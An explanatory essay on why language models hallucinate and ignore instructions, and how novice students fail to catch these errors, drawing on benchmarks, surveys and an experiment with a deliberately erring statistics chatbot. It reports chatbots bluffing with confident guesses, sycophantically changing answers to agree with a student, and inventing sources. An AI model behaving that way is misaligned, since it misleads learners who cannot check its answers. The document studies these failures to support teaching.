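# Hallucination, ignored instructions and support for beginners who learn with large language models

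## Wrong answers, ignored instructions and why beginners need support

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Students in programming, engineering and statistics courses use these chatbots to explain concepts, write and fix code, and check their own solutions. Much of what they get back is right, but some of it is false, and some ignores what the student or teacher asked for. Professionals get the same kinds of errors but usually know enough about the subject to notice them. Beginners are still learning the subject, often from the same chatbot, so they may not know enough to judge its answers.

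### Two different faults

A hallucination is a false or made-up statement that a language model presents as true. An instruction-following failure is an answer that breaks or ignores part of the model's instructions, whether or not the answer is true.

A single exercise from a first programming course can lead a chatbot to hallucinate or to ignore an instruction. Students must sort a list of exam marks in ascending order in Python by writing the loop themselves, without calling a ready-made sorting function. If a chatbot replies with `sorted(marks)`, the program is correct and will pass every test of its output, but the chatbot has ignored the instruction. Another reply might contain a proper loop that exchanges neighbouring marks with `marks.swap(i, j)`. This follows the rule, but the model has made up the `swap` method, which Python lists do not have. The name is plausible because other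 programming languages offer something similar. A reply that calls `marks.quick_sort()` has both faults, because the method does not exist and would break the rule if it did.

Different checks catch these errors. When the student runs the code with the invented `swap`, Python stops within a second and shows an error message. Code that uses `sorted(marks)` runs without an error, so the student may hear of the problem only from the marker. To find it earlier, the student must compare the program with the assignment sheet and recognise `sorted` as a ready-made sorting function. A false explanation of a statistical concept is even harder to catch, because no interpreter checks prose.

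Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it ignored that instruction and gave three different dates, all wrong. Besides getting facts about the outside world wrong, a model can contradict the material it has been given. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK, which has one. A chatbot that misdescribes code a student has just pasted in makes the same kind of error, but the student can at least check the answer against the code.

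### Where false answers come from

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, in which sentences aren't labelled true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so models stop making errors in them as they grow. An arbitrary fact that appears only once or twice, such as a stranger's birthday, follows no pattern that the model can learn. In programming, Python's basic grammar is like spelling, while the exact options of a little-used library function are more like the birthday.

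Kalai and colleagues give the point a mathematical form. They imagine a sorting task in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the job is to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove a lower limit on how often the model produces errors when it generates text:

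error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text at that threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small as well. If the data give no clue to the right date, the sorter errs half the time. Twice that rate is 100 per cent, and because the other two terms are small, the limit is close to that. A related result concerns facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of all birthdays occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

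The proof assumes error-free training text, a more favourable condition than real training offers. A finished chatbot could still avoid hallucinating by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training has not made this reply more common because of how models are tested. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, and a blank is worth nothing. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore tune them to guess. If tests subtracted a point for each wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would earn an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p exceeds one half.

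The usual practice of scoring models on accuracy alone can hide how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 24 per cent of the time and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 per cent, so o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 75 per cent of the questions and declined to answer 1 per cent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26 per cent and declined 52 per cent.

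Kalai and colleagues compare a chatbot's guesses to the bluffs of students in written exams. The comparison is apt, but it matters for teaching that the student who receives a chatbot's guess, unlike an examiner, does not know the answer.

### Why instructions get lost

Models follow most single instructions reasonably well, but they have more trouble as the number of instructions grows. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with between one and twelve rules that a simple program can check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Each added rule lowered the average success rate on individual rules only a little, but the success rate on all of them together fell sharply. With eight rules, the models followed any given one about 41 per cent of the time and all eight in 5.7 per cent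 of cases. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules less than half the time when there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

Vasileva looked for pairs of rules that interfere with each other and found little evidence of them. Failures were nearly independent, so the chances of following each rule roughly multiply. A model that follows each rule nine times in ten would follow five together only about 59 per cent of the time. A coursework prompt can easily reach five rules by specifying the programming language, naming the function, forbidding a library, setting the style of comments and asking for a hint instead of a solution. Asking the models to correct their own output, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle only one or two more rules before performance collapsed. The tasks were artificial and the panel lacks the newest models,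 so the thresholds have probably moved, but the chances still multiply for any model that follows each rule imperfectly.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prohibitions that models often break, such as a request to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris". Its experiments looked at the internal workings of one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prohibition lowered the probability of the banned word when the model obeyed, but much less or not at all when it failed. "Put this list in order" makes `sorted` a likely answer in much the same way, although a study of one small model cannot show that larger ones fail for the same reason. Larger models do still fail at times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test made up of elementary tasks that at least one of five leading models got wrong in mid-2026. Of its 136 groups of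 tasks, 13 concern strict prohibitions or formatting rules that go against a model's natural output.

A model can also receive conflicting instructions. A teacher who sets up a course chatbot usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the student types anything. The student's request may contradict it. In a test prompt from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt required English only and the user demanded French only. The model wrote a long passage in French and then drifted into English, so it followed neither instruction. With the languages swapped, it wrote entirely in French, as the system prompt required. A teacher who saw only one of these results could not have predicted the other.

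Vague requests lead to failures that are harder to notice. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), a classification of faults in software that relies on language models, a model given an ambiguous prompt tends to adopt one interpretation without clarifying what the user meant. Its later reasoning can then be sound but address the wrong task. Beginners are likely to run into this often, because they are still learning to state programming or statistical problems precisely. Models can also follow fewer instructions as a conversation gets longer. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test in which a small model followed 89 per cent of active rules at the first turn but 65 per cent at the eighth.

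### How often models guess in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis regularly publishes a measure of false answers called Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An automated system draws questions from authoritative publications in fields such as law, health, engineering and software, and keeps those that are hard for leading models. The models answer without web search or other tools and are told to respond only if they are confident. A grading model then sorts the replies. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the question counts as not attempted.

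The measure called the hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are false. It is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* figures from the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, was 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per hundred and about 10 that were partial or declined. So when the model's knowledge ran out, on 32 questions per hundred, it gave a wrong answer about 22 times, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 70 per cent.

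Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which implies about 59 right answers, between 4 and 5 wrong ones, and 37 partial or declined per 100 questions. So the model with the most correct answers was not the best at avoiding a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. For a student who cannot check answers, the share of definite answers that are wrong may be a more useful comparison. Leaving partial answers aside, that share was about one in four for Claude Fable 5.1 and about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon on these questions. However, Gemini 4 Carbon's more cautious approach left more questions unanswered. A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

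Progress has been quick. When Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero, the score for refusing every question. The present version dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old set, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 understates the improvement. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, so capable models evidently don't have to guess often. Test scoring has also begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis now gives a low hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent in its general index of model quality, alongside 10 per cent for accuracy on the same questions.

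A leading model will be right far more often on introductory material than in these tests. The Omniscience questions are ones that only an expert in the field should be able to answer, and many chatbots can search the web, so these results are not error rates for homework. Kelly and colleagues give a better sense of performance on easy tasks, though they chose tasks that some model had failed. Their five best models succeeded on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, and nearly three quarters of all wrong answers in the study involved reading images. The average for those five models fell to 85.8 per cent when a group of tasks counted as solved only if the model succeeded across repeated attempts and close variants. A student who has seen a chatbot solve one exercise therefore cannot safely assume that it will solve a similar one.

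Rarer errors are in one respect harder to deal with. Users learn to be careful with a tool that fails every third time, but a beginner has little reason to check the answers of one that fails every fiftieth time.

### The novice's problem

A novice here is a learner who lacks the subject knowledge needed to judge an answer unaided. The term refers to knowledge of a particular subject, not general ability, so a doctor taking a first statistics course is a novice in statistics despite being an expert in medicine.

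Suppose the doctor asks a chatbot what a p-value of 0.03 means, and it confidently answers that there is a 3 per cent probability that the null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect, is true. This is wrong. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. The doctor probably asked because they didn't know this definition, and without it they can't notice the error.

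A human helper who is out of their depth tends to hesitate, become vague or misuse technical words, and people rely on these signs. A language model's prose gives far fewer of them because, as explained above in the account of pretraining, models learn the patterns of fluency and correct spelling almost perfectly, whether or not the fact in the sentence was learnable. Kalai and colleagues also observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" where an honest guess would be some time in autumn. A model can therefore give a precise date, which would usually suggest knowledge in a person, without knowing the answer.

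Verification means checking an answer against independent evidence, such as a textbook, a test run or a second source. Novices can do this, and the doctor could look up the p-value in a few minutes. But checking takes time, and the learner must first suspect an error and know which of twenty fluent sentences to look up. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute, because models tend to agree with the user even when this makes their answers less accurate. Learners are therefore likely to over-rely on the chatbot, which means accepting output that is wrong. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) treats checking as part of how students learn with a chatbot, as well as a safeguard against cheating.

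### Scaffolding, and where support can act

In education, scaffolding is help that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the metaphor in 1976, in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*. They studied thirty children aged three to five as a tutor helped them build a pyramid out of interlocking wooden blocks, a task beyond most of them on their own. The tutor caught the child's interest, simplified the task, kept the child on course, pointed out where a construction differed from a correct one, eased frustration and, where necessary, demonstrated a step. She let each child do as much as possible unaided and offered more help only when the child ran into difficulty. The oldest children turned to her mainly when they were stuck or wanted to check a construction. Later writers called the gradual withdrawal of help "fading" and treated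 it as part of what distinguishes a scaffold from a permanent aid.

The 1976 study relied on two conditions that a chatbot does not guarantee: the tutor knew how the blocks fitted together, and the children could often recognise a correct construction before they could make one. Wood, Bruner and Ross regarded this recognition as necessary for learning from such help. Unlike blocks that do not fit, a mistaken explanation of a p-value is not visibly wrong to a novice, so novices who learn from a chatbot need support in judging answers as well as in solving problems.

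Such support can act at several points between the model and the student:

- The model itself. A course can choose one that guesses less, or supply it with reliable material. In retrieval grounding, software fetches passages from chosen documents, such as the lecture notes, and the model answers from them.
- The manner of its answers. A system prompt can ask for hints in place of solutions, for questions back to the student, or for an open statement of doubt.
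- A check before delivery. A second program or model can run the code, or compare the answer with the teacher's rules, before the student sees anything.
- The student's skill. Lessons and exercises can show what hallucinations look like and give practice in verification.
- The rules of use. A teacher can decide when students may consult a chatbot and what they must do with the answer. Guardrails, rules or filters that limit what a teaching chatbot may say, enforce some of these decisions in software.

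A better model or an automatic check reduces the number of errors that reach students, but it does not make them better at finding the rest, and it stops protecting them when they switch to a different chatbot. Students who learn to verify answers can use that skill with any chatbot, but verification is hardest for those who know the least. Hints and rules of use are closest to scaffolding in the original sense, because a teacher can relax them as the learner improves. However, they depend on the model following instructions, and a chatbot told to give only hints may still provide the whole program.

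## What computing students say goes wrong

In two recent surveys, computing students described in their own words what goes wrong when they use chatbots. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students in the autumn of 2025, asking what hallucinations they had seen, how they recognised them, and why they thought models hallucinate. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (Ibitoye and Popoola, 2026) surveyed 225 students between February and April 2026, most of them in computing and ranging from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Few of the students in either survey were strictly novices. The engineering students were close to graduating, so they were better placed than a beginner to notice a wrong answer about circuits or code.

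### The failures students remember

Shoufan and Esmaeil sorted 87 comments about faults into seven groups. Nearly a quarter concerned citations that were wrong or did not exist. One student asked a chatbot where its ideas came from and received a list of invented sources. Fabricated facts came next. One student looked up the dates and achievements in a scientist's biography and found that some were false. Other students complained of answers that were wrong but convincing. The code one student received for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board popular in teaching, looked correct but did not work.

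Students also used "hallucination" for problems other than false statements. Fourteen per cent of the comments described answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Some students reported that the model ignored files they had attached or added assumptions they had never made. These problems are closer to failures to follow instructions, and students raised them even though the question mentioned only hallucination. A question about ignored instructions would probably have drawn more such reports.

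Correcting the chatbot did not always help. Some students described a loop in which the model suggested a fix, the fix failed, and the model eventually returned to its original suggestion. Others found that the model changed its answers too easily. One watched it "jump from pin number to pin number contradicting itself constantly", presumably while trying to find out where to connect a wire. Another noticed that the model would rework a problem to match a student's solution even when it was wrong, which is sycophancy. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that an apology followed by a new answer looks the same whether or not the new answer is right. The student with the wire can't tell whether the model has found the correct pin or only changed its answer because the student objected.

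False citations may top the list because they are easy to check. One search can show that a paper does not exist, but finding a flaw in an argument requires understanding it. Shoufan and Esmaeil give a similar reason for the many errors students reported in programming and electronics, the students' own subjects. But students presumably also ask about these subjects most, so they would meet more errors there anyway. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

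### How students decide that an answer is wrong

In slightly more than half of the 96 usable comments on detection, students described relying on an impression rather than checking the answer. They became suspicious when an answer seemed illogical or unexpected, was long-winded or beside the point, or came without sources. One student looked for answers far from the expected one "even though you don't know how to solve it".

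Such impressions have some value. Anyone who has attended a first lecture on probability should notice that a probability of 1.4 is wrong. But impressions work best against answers that are absurd or badly written, and the same group of students had also described false answers that were convincing. Impressions also depend on what the student already believes, so a student with a misconception may find the correct answer stranger than the wrong one.

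The other 46 per cent of comments mentioned some form of verification. Of these, 70 per cent (about 31 comments) described checking against something outside the chatbot, such as lecture slides, a textbook, a web search or a test run of the code. The remaining 30 per cent (about 13) described going back to the same model, either to repeat the question or to ask for more detail, a source or a confidence estimate. A second reply from the same model is not independent evidence, and its value depends on what the student asks for.

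### Asking the model how sure it is

A stated confidence of 90 per cent is informative if about nine in ten such answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each time for an answer and the probability *p* that it was correct. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Someone who picks one of four options at random and states 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

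Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better than that, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, was the worst by a wide margin. So a chatbot's statement of confidence can be useful, but a student who uses whichever chatbot is free can't easily tell whether it is.

Even where a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy, it may stay too high on hard questions to warn students. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between the two, but also that stated confidence changed too little as tasks became more difficult. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from research mathematics, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted 100 open conjectures in geometric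 analysis. The model put its chance of success at 62 per cent on average and solved about 10 per cent, though it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. Coursework is far easier than this, but students similarly have reason to recheck an answer when the model's confidence is low, and high confidence is not a good reason to skip the check.

One cause is that models are overconfident in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six openly available models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared in the model's own earlier message, and in the other the user supplied the same answer in the same words. On a set of general knowledge questions, the models' confidence averaged 18 percentage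 points higher when the answer was presented as their own, and about 27 points higher when they chose from a verbal scale running from "very low" to "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's made the confidence figures more accurate, so a student could paste an answer into a new chat as if it were their own work and ask how likely it is to be correct. The models tested were fairly small, though, and this may not work with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user.

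Experiments on models' internal activity suggest that the problem is partly in how models report their confidence. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's internal activity contains a fairly accurate signal of whether its answer is right, but its stated confidence varies almost independently of that signal. Researchers with access to the model's internals can read the signal and adjust the stated confidence to match, but students using a chat window cannot.

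Asking a model to elaborate has a similar weakness, because a model can explain itself well and still judge badly. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages of their writers, then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. When given the answers without any background, the same model had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest confidence. This is a small case study with only three texts, but it suggests that a thoughtful explanation is not good evidence of a reliable answer.

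If the student asks for a source, the model may invent one, as several of Shoufan and Esmaeil's respondents found. It may also misreport a real one. One student who asked for a summary of a scientific paper got statistics and references that did not appear in it. Asking for a source helps only once the student cross-checks the answer by opening the source and finding the passage.

### Asking the same question again

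One of the engineering students reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is usually guessing. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers good support for this. It compares 30 replies to the same question and finds that correct replies tend to resemble one another more than wrong ones do. For example, asking DeepSeek-V3 again for Adam Kalai's birthday would have shown that it was guessing.

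Inconsistent answers suggest an error, but consistent answers are much weaker evidence of correctness, because a model can repeat the same error. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two related models the same medical question about a pregnant woman several times, changing only the order of the answer options. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy, so someone who checked the answer by asking again would have felt reassured.

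Ganesh and colleagues found that the mix of random and stable errors depends on the subject matter. When the form of the prompt changed, models changed their answers to more than half of a set of medical questions, although their overall accuracy hardly moved. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, errors were mostly consistent. Ganesh and colleagues also concluded that the automatic methods they examined for detecting hallucinations detect consistency instead of correctness. Misconceptions matter a great deal in teaching. For example, the common misreading of a p-value appears in plenty of published text, so a model that has picked it up could well repeat it at every attempt.

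Consistency is even less reassuring on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that models carrying out tasks in several steps were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time when they took much the same steps on repeated attempts, against 41 to 65 per cent when their steps varied widely. On hard tasks, however, the scoring counted 52 of 61 cases of consistent behaviour as wrong, and about 70 per cent of those 52 were genuine instances of a model settling on a wrong answer. A student therefore has reason to check an answer that changes, but one that stays the same may still be wrong.

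A different follow-up question may help more than repeating the same one. In October 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described an example from Mike Caulfield, who works on methods for checking online information. Google's AI search sometimes repeated a well-known piece of misinformation about a photograph. When Caulfield asked it for the evidence for and against the photo being real, the reply began neutrally and correctly concluded that the photo was not what people claimed. This is one anecdote, but the approach has advantages over "are you sure?" because it gives the model a reason to bring in outside material and does not reveal which answer the user hopes for.

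### What students think causes hallucination

How students check depends partly on what they think a chatbot is. Many of Shoufan and Esmaeil's respondents pictured something like a search engine, which looks for an answer in a database and makes one up if it finds none. Others blamed a bug in the algorithm, and one thought hallucination happens when "tokens get very large" (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). These were senior computer engineering students, so there is little reason to expect students in an introductory statistics course to understand chatbots better.

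The database picture is wrong about how a language model produces text, but it has some basis. Many chatbots do search the web, and the ten or so comments that blamed gaps in the training data were partly right. But the picture wrongly suggests that a model is reliable wherever the information exists. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK even though the word was in the prompt, and Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis of errors also covers models that search and retrieve documents. A student who thinks of the chatbot as a database may check obscure facts elsewhere but trust it on a standard concept or a file they have just uploaded.

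Other explanations were more accurate. Among the comments that blamed the way models generate text, more than 40 per cent mentioned statistical prediction. One student had never seen the chatbot admit that it had no answer and concluded that it answers for the sake of answering, which resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing. But students can understand why models hallucinate and still not know which sentence in a particular reply is wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test whether the students with better explanations caught more errors.

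### More steering than checking

Ibitoye and Popoola's larger survey found similar problems. Students described 106 difficulties in their own words. Of these, 46 concerned incorrect, fabricated or contradictory information, and 31 concerned answers that were generic or strayed from the prompt or the course. Another 16 concerned reasoning that students found hard to trust or follow. The other 13 concerned excessive complexity, refusals, technical trouble and over-reliance. In a closed question, about 84 per cent of students agreed that they had received incorrect or misleading answers. That percentage fits a group of 31 people, not the 166 who reportedly answered, so the written comments are the safer evidence.

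When Ibitoye and Popoola asked which strategy worked best, students mostly described ways of guiding the model. They mentioned supplying detailed context 46 times and verifying its answers 16 times. Detailed context can make answers less generic, but it does less to prevent false ones, since a chatbot given the whole assignment sheet can still make up a Python method.

The gap between 46 and 16 may not reflect how many students check the model's output. The question asked for the most effective strategy "for getting useful results", which invites answers about prompting, so a student who checks everything might still have named context. The count of 16 may also be too high. Ibitoye and Popoola's example of verification is a quote from a student who uses the model to check answers when there is no answer key, which means relying on the model's output rather than testing it.

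Ibitoye and Popoola arrange the strategies into a scheme they call Probe-Monitor-Shape. Probing means finding out what the model can usefully provide, monitoring means checking what it returns, and shaping means constraining its output.

| Move | What students described | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Rephrasing the question (22), asking the model what it needs to know (7), setting a goal beforehand (3) | 32 |
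| Monitor | Verifying (16), combining the answer with other sources (4) | 20 |
| Shape | Supplying context (46), setting a format or rules (13) | 59 |

The scheme borrows from the theory of self-regulated learning, in which learners plan their work, watch and control it as they go, and then reflect on the result before the next round. Probing corresponds to planning, while monitoring and shaping correspond to self-observation and self-control. Reflection has no clear counterpart, which matters for learning because a student can steer a chatbot to a correct program without ever asking what they now understand.

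Ibitoye and Popoola call the scheme a heuristic, not a validated model. They derived it from students' descriptions of their own habits and did not show that a student who monitors more has fewer problems. They describe many of the strategies as improvised and uneven, and suggest that courses give students structured practice, especially in checking. Some difficulties, such as technical faults, fall outside the scheme because no prompt will fix them.

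The emphasis on steering fits a belief that failures come from bad prompts. In Duke University's *AI Accuracy and Limitations*, 87 per cent of surveyed students agreed that AI's effectiveness depends on the quality of the prompt, and 75 per cent agreed that it gives inaccurate answers. Students evidently know that chatbots make mistakes, but it is much harder for them to tell which answers are wrong.

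### An earlier survey, and the errors nobody reports

Students also had that difficulty with much weaker models. *Analyzing LLM Usage in an Advanced Computing Class in India* (Garg, Saini and colleagues, 2024) covers a distributed systems course with 411 students, most of whom used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Students worked in groups of up to three, and one member filled in a form for the group after each of three assignments. About 56 per cent of responses ticked "difficulty distinguishing between correct and incorrect solutions" from a list of challenges. Among 136 free-text answers, 19 per cent asked for better understanding of context and better instruction following, while fewer than 1 per cent mentioned hallucination. The form of the question mattered a lot, since students rarely named false answers as a problem unless it was on a list.

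Garg and colleagues also collected the chats. Researchers who knew the subject read 213 of them and judged about 97 per cent of the replies useful. Some of the failed replies gave incomplete code when asked for a complete solution. Rarely, a reply gave code for Flask, a tool for building websites, when the question was about the messaging software RabbitMQ. A 3 per cent failure rate can still lead to widespread complaints, because a group that sends thirty prompts has about a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one bad reply, if failures are independent.

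In all three surveys, students could report only the failures they had noticed, so the counts leave out false explanations they believed and broken rules that nobody spotted. These missing errors are unlikely to be a random sample, since they will be concentrated where students know least. Students' self-assessments offer little help in estimating how many there are. *Critical thinking and prompt engineering in the AI era* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own prompt-writing ability did not match their competence, and their ratings of their ability to catch errors may be no more accurate. Chat logs provide some of the missing information, but the readers in Garg and colleagues' study judged whether replies were useful, not whether students had accepted something false. To measure what students miss, researchers need to know in advance where the errors are, which they can do by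 planting them.

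## A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how many of a chatbot's errors learners miss. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics in an environment much like Coursera, a platform for online courses, and programmed it to make factual errors they had designed for the topic the learner was studying.

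The experiment had 177 participants, including college students and adult learners, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Tiffany Li's university. Participants worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help. They could check its answers with an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small cash bonus to encourage reports.

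On average, a learner in the experiment had only about a 15 per cent chance of successfully reporting an error, even though learners were paid for finding mistakes and saw a button under each reply reminding them that there might be one. Students doing ordinary homework rarely have either, so they have much less reason to check.

In an invented example of such an error, a learner wants to know how precise a sample average is and needs the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. The chatbot's formula divides by the sample size itself. For a standard deviation of 12 and 36 observations, the correct answer is 12 ÷ 6, or 2, but the chatbot's formula gives about 0.33. The learner may do the arithmetic perfectly and still get every problem of this type wrong. A value of 0.33 doesn't look strange to someone who has never calculated a standard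 error, although the textbook would reveal the mistake in a minute.

Participants who encountered errors averaged 25 to 30 per cent on the practice problems, compared with 60 to 66 per cent in a group whose chatbot made no errors. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered self-efficacy, a learner's belief that they can succeed at a task. This may be because learners who fail after applying a false rule don't know where the mistake came from and blame themselves.

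### How the researchers estimated the harm

Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental. In a true experiment, chance alone decides who receives which treatment, so any earlier differences between the groups are due to luck. A quasi-experiment doesn't guarantee this. Participants also used the chatbot as they saw fit, and those who found a topic hard may have asked more questions and met more errors. They would probably have scored lower anyway, so a simple comparison of averages could overstate how much of the gap the chatbot caused.

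Causal inference is a family of methods for dealing with this problem. Analysts identify factors that could affect both a learner's exposure to errors and their score, such as prior knowledge of statistics, and then compare learners who are similar in those factors. They can't adjust directly for factors they didn't measure, so some doubt always remains.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values and revises it using the data. Suppose that learners report 3 of 20 planted errors, and that every reporting rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The analysis would give a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is between about 5 and 36 per cent. With 30 reports for 200 errors, the range would narrow to about 11 to 21 per cent. The method suits a study of many small groups of learners because it gives a wide range when there are few data, rather than only a verdict on whether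 an effect exists.

An unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be very large to produce a gap of 30 points or more, so the errors almost certainly did harm, although how much is less certain. The scores come from practice during the learning session and don't measure whether a learner would still believe the false rule a month later.

### Why checking failed

In surveys and interviews, some participants said they had checked a reply only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This works reasonably well for an expert, but a beginner who half remembers dividing by the sample size to calculate an average may even take the false formula for the standard error as confirmation of that memory.

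Other participants accepted the chatbot's answers unchecked because they assumed it knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li points out that chatbots' eloquence and confidence make them appear competent. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often. Distrust may have led them to check more, but finding errors could also have lowered their trust.

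The textbook and the search engines could not help learners who saw no reason to use them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments on how people respond to false answers, note that people in cooperative conversation rarely stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Learners are trying to finish the problem set, and a fluent reply that lets them continue does not prompt them to check whether it is true.

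### Who suffered most

Li's team found that non-native English speakers and participants with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Female participants and those with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in practice accuracy when they met errors.

A learner who doesn't report an error has not necessarily been misled by it. Someone who already knows how to calculate a standard error may skim past the false rule and still solve the problem from memory, but someone without that knowledge has only the false rule to work from. Non-native speakers who stumble over a sentence may doubt their own English before they doubt the chatbot, though this is a guess. The larger drop for women has no obvious explanation. The study divided its 177 participants in several ways, so someone should repeat the result before anyone designs support around it.

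Knowing a subject does not fully protect people from a chatbot's errors either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free suggestions.

Li suggests that teachers keep such chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time and introduce them later, for instance when students revise for a test. This fits the finding about prior knowledge, but the experiment did not compare early with late use. Waiting would also withhold the chatbot when many students most want an explanation. In the doctoral dissertation *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, Li (2025) covers both chatbots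 and automatic marking of short answers, and advises institutions to assess the likely impact on learners before they deploy either.

### What a missing report means

Learners reported 15 per cent of the errors, but they may have noticed more. Some might have suspected an error but said nothing because they couldn't confirm it, or been sure of it but thought the bonus too small to bother. Others might never have read the sentence that contained it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbots' answers in real conversations, notes more generally that conversation records leave users' private beliefs largely unobserved.

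Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, verification and reliance separately. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may need checking, and reliance is how the answer affects what the person does. They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, because people can look something up and still miss the error. In one experiment they review, 77 people used a chatbot into which researchers had inserted plausible misinformation. Accepting the misinformation despite hesitation was one of the habits that distinguished the people who over-relied most, and a report button would not have recorded that hesitation.

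The practice scores limit how many learners could have noticed the error without reporting it. Suppose that a share *s* of learners noticed the error, found the right answer and then did as well as the group without errors, while everyone else got every problem wrong. The average score in the error group would then be *s* times the average in the other group. On the most generous reading of the figures, 30 per cent against 60, *s* is one half. Using the middle of each range, it is about 44 per cent. In practice, learners who believe something false still get some problems right, which lowers *s* further. If they got one problem in five right, *s* would be about 17 per cent using the middle figures, close to the reporting rate.

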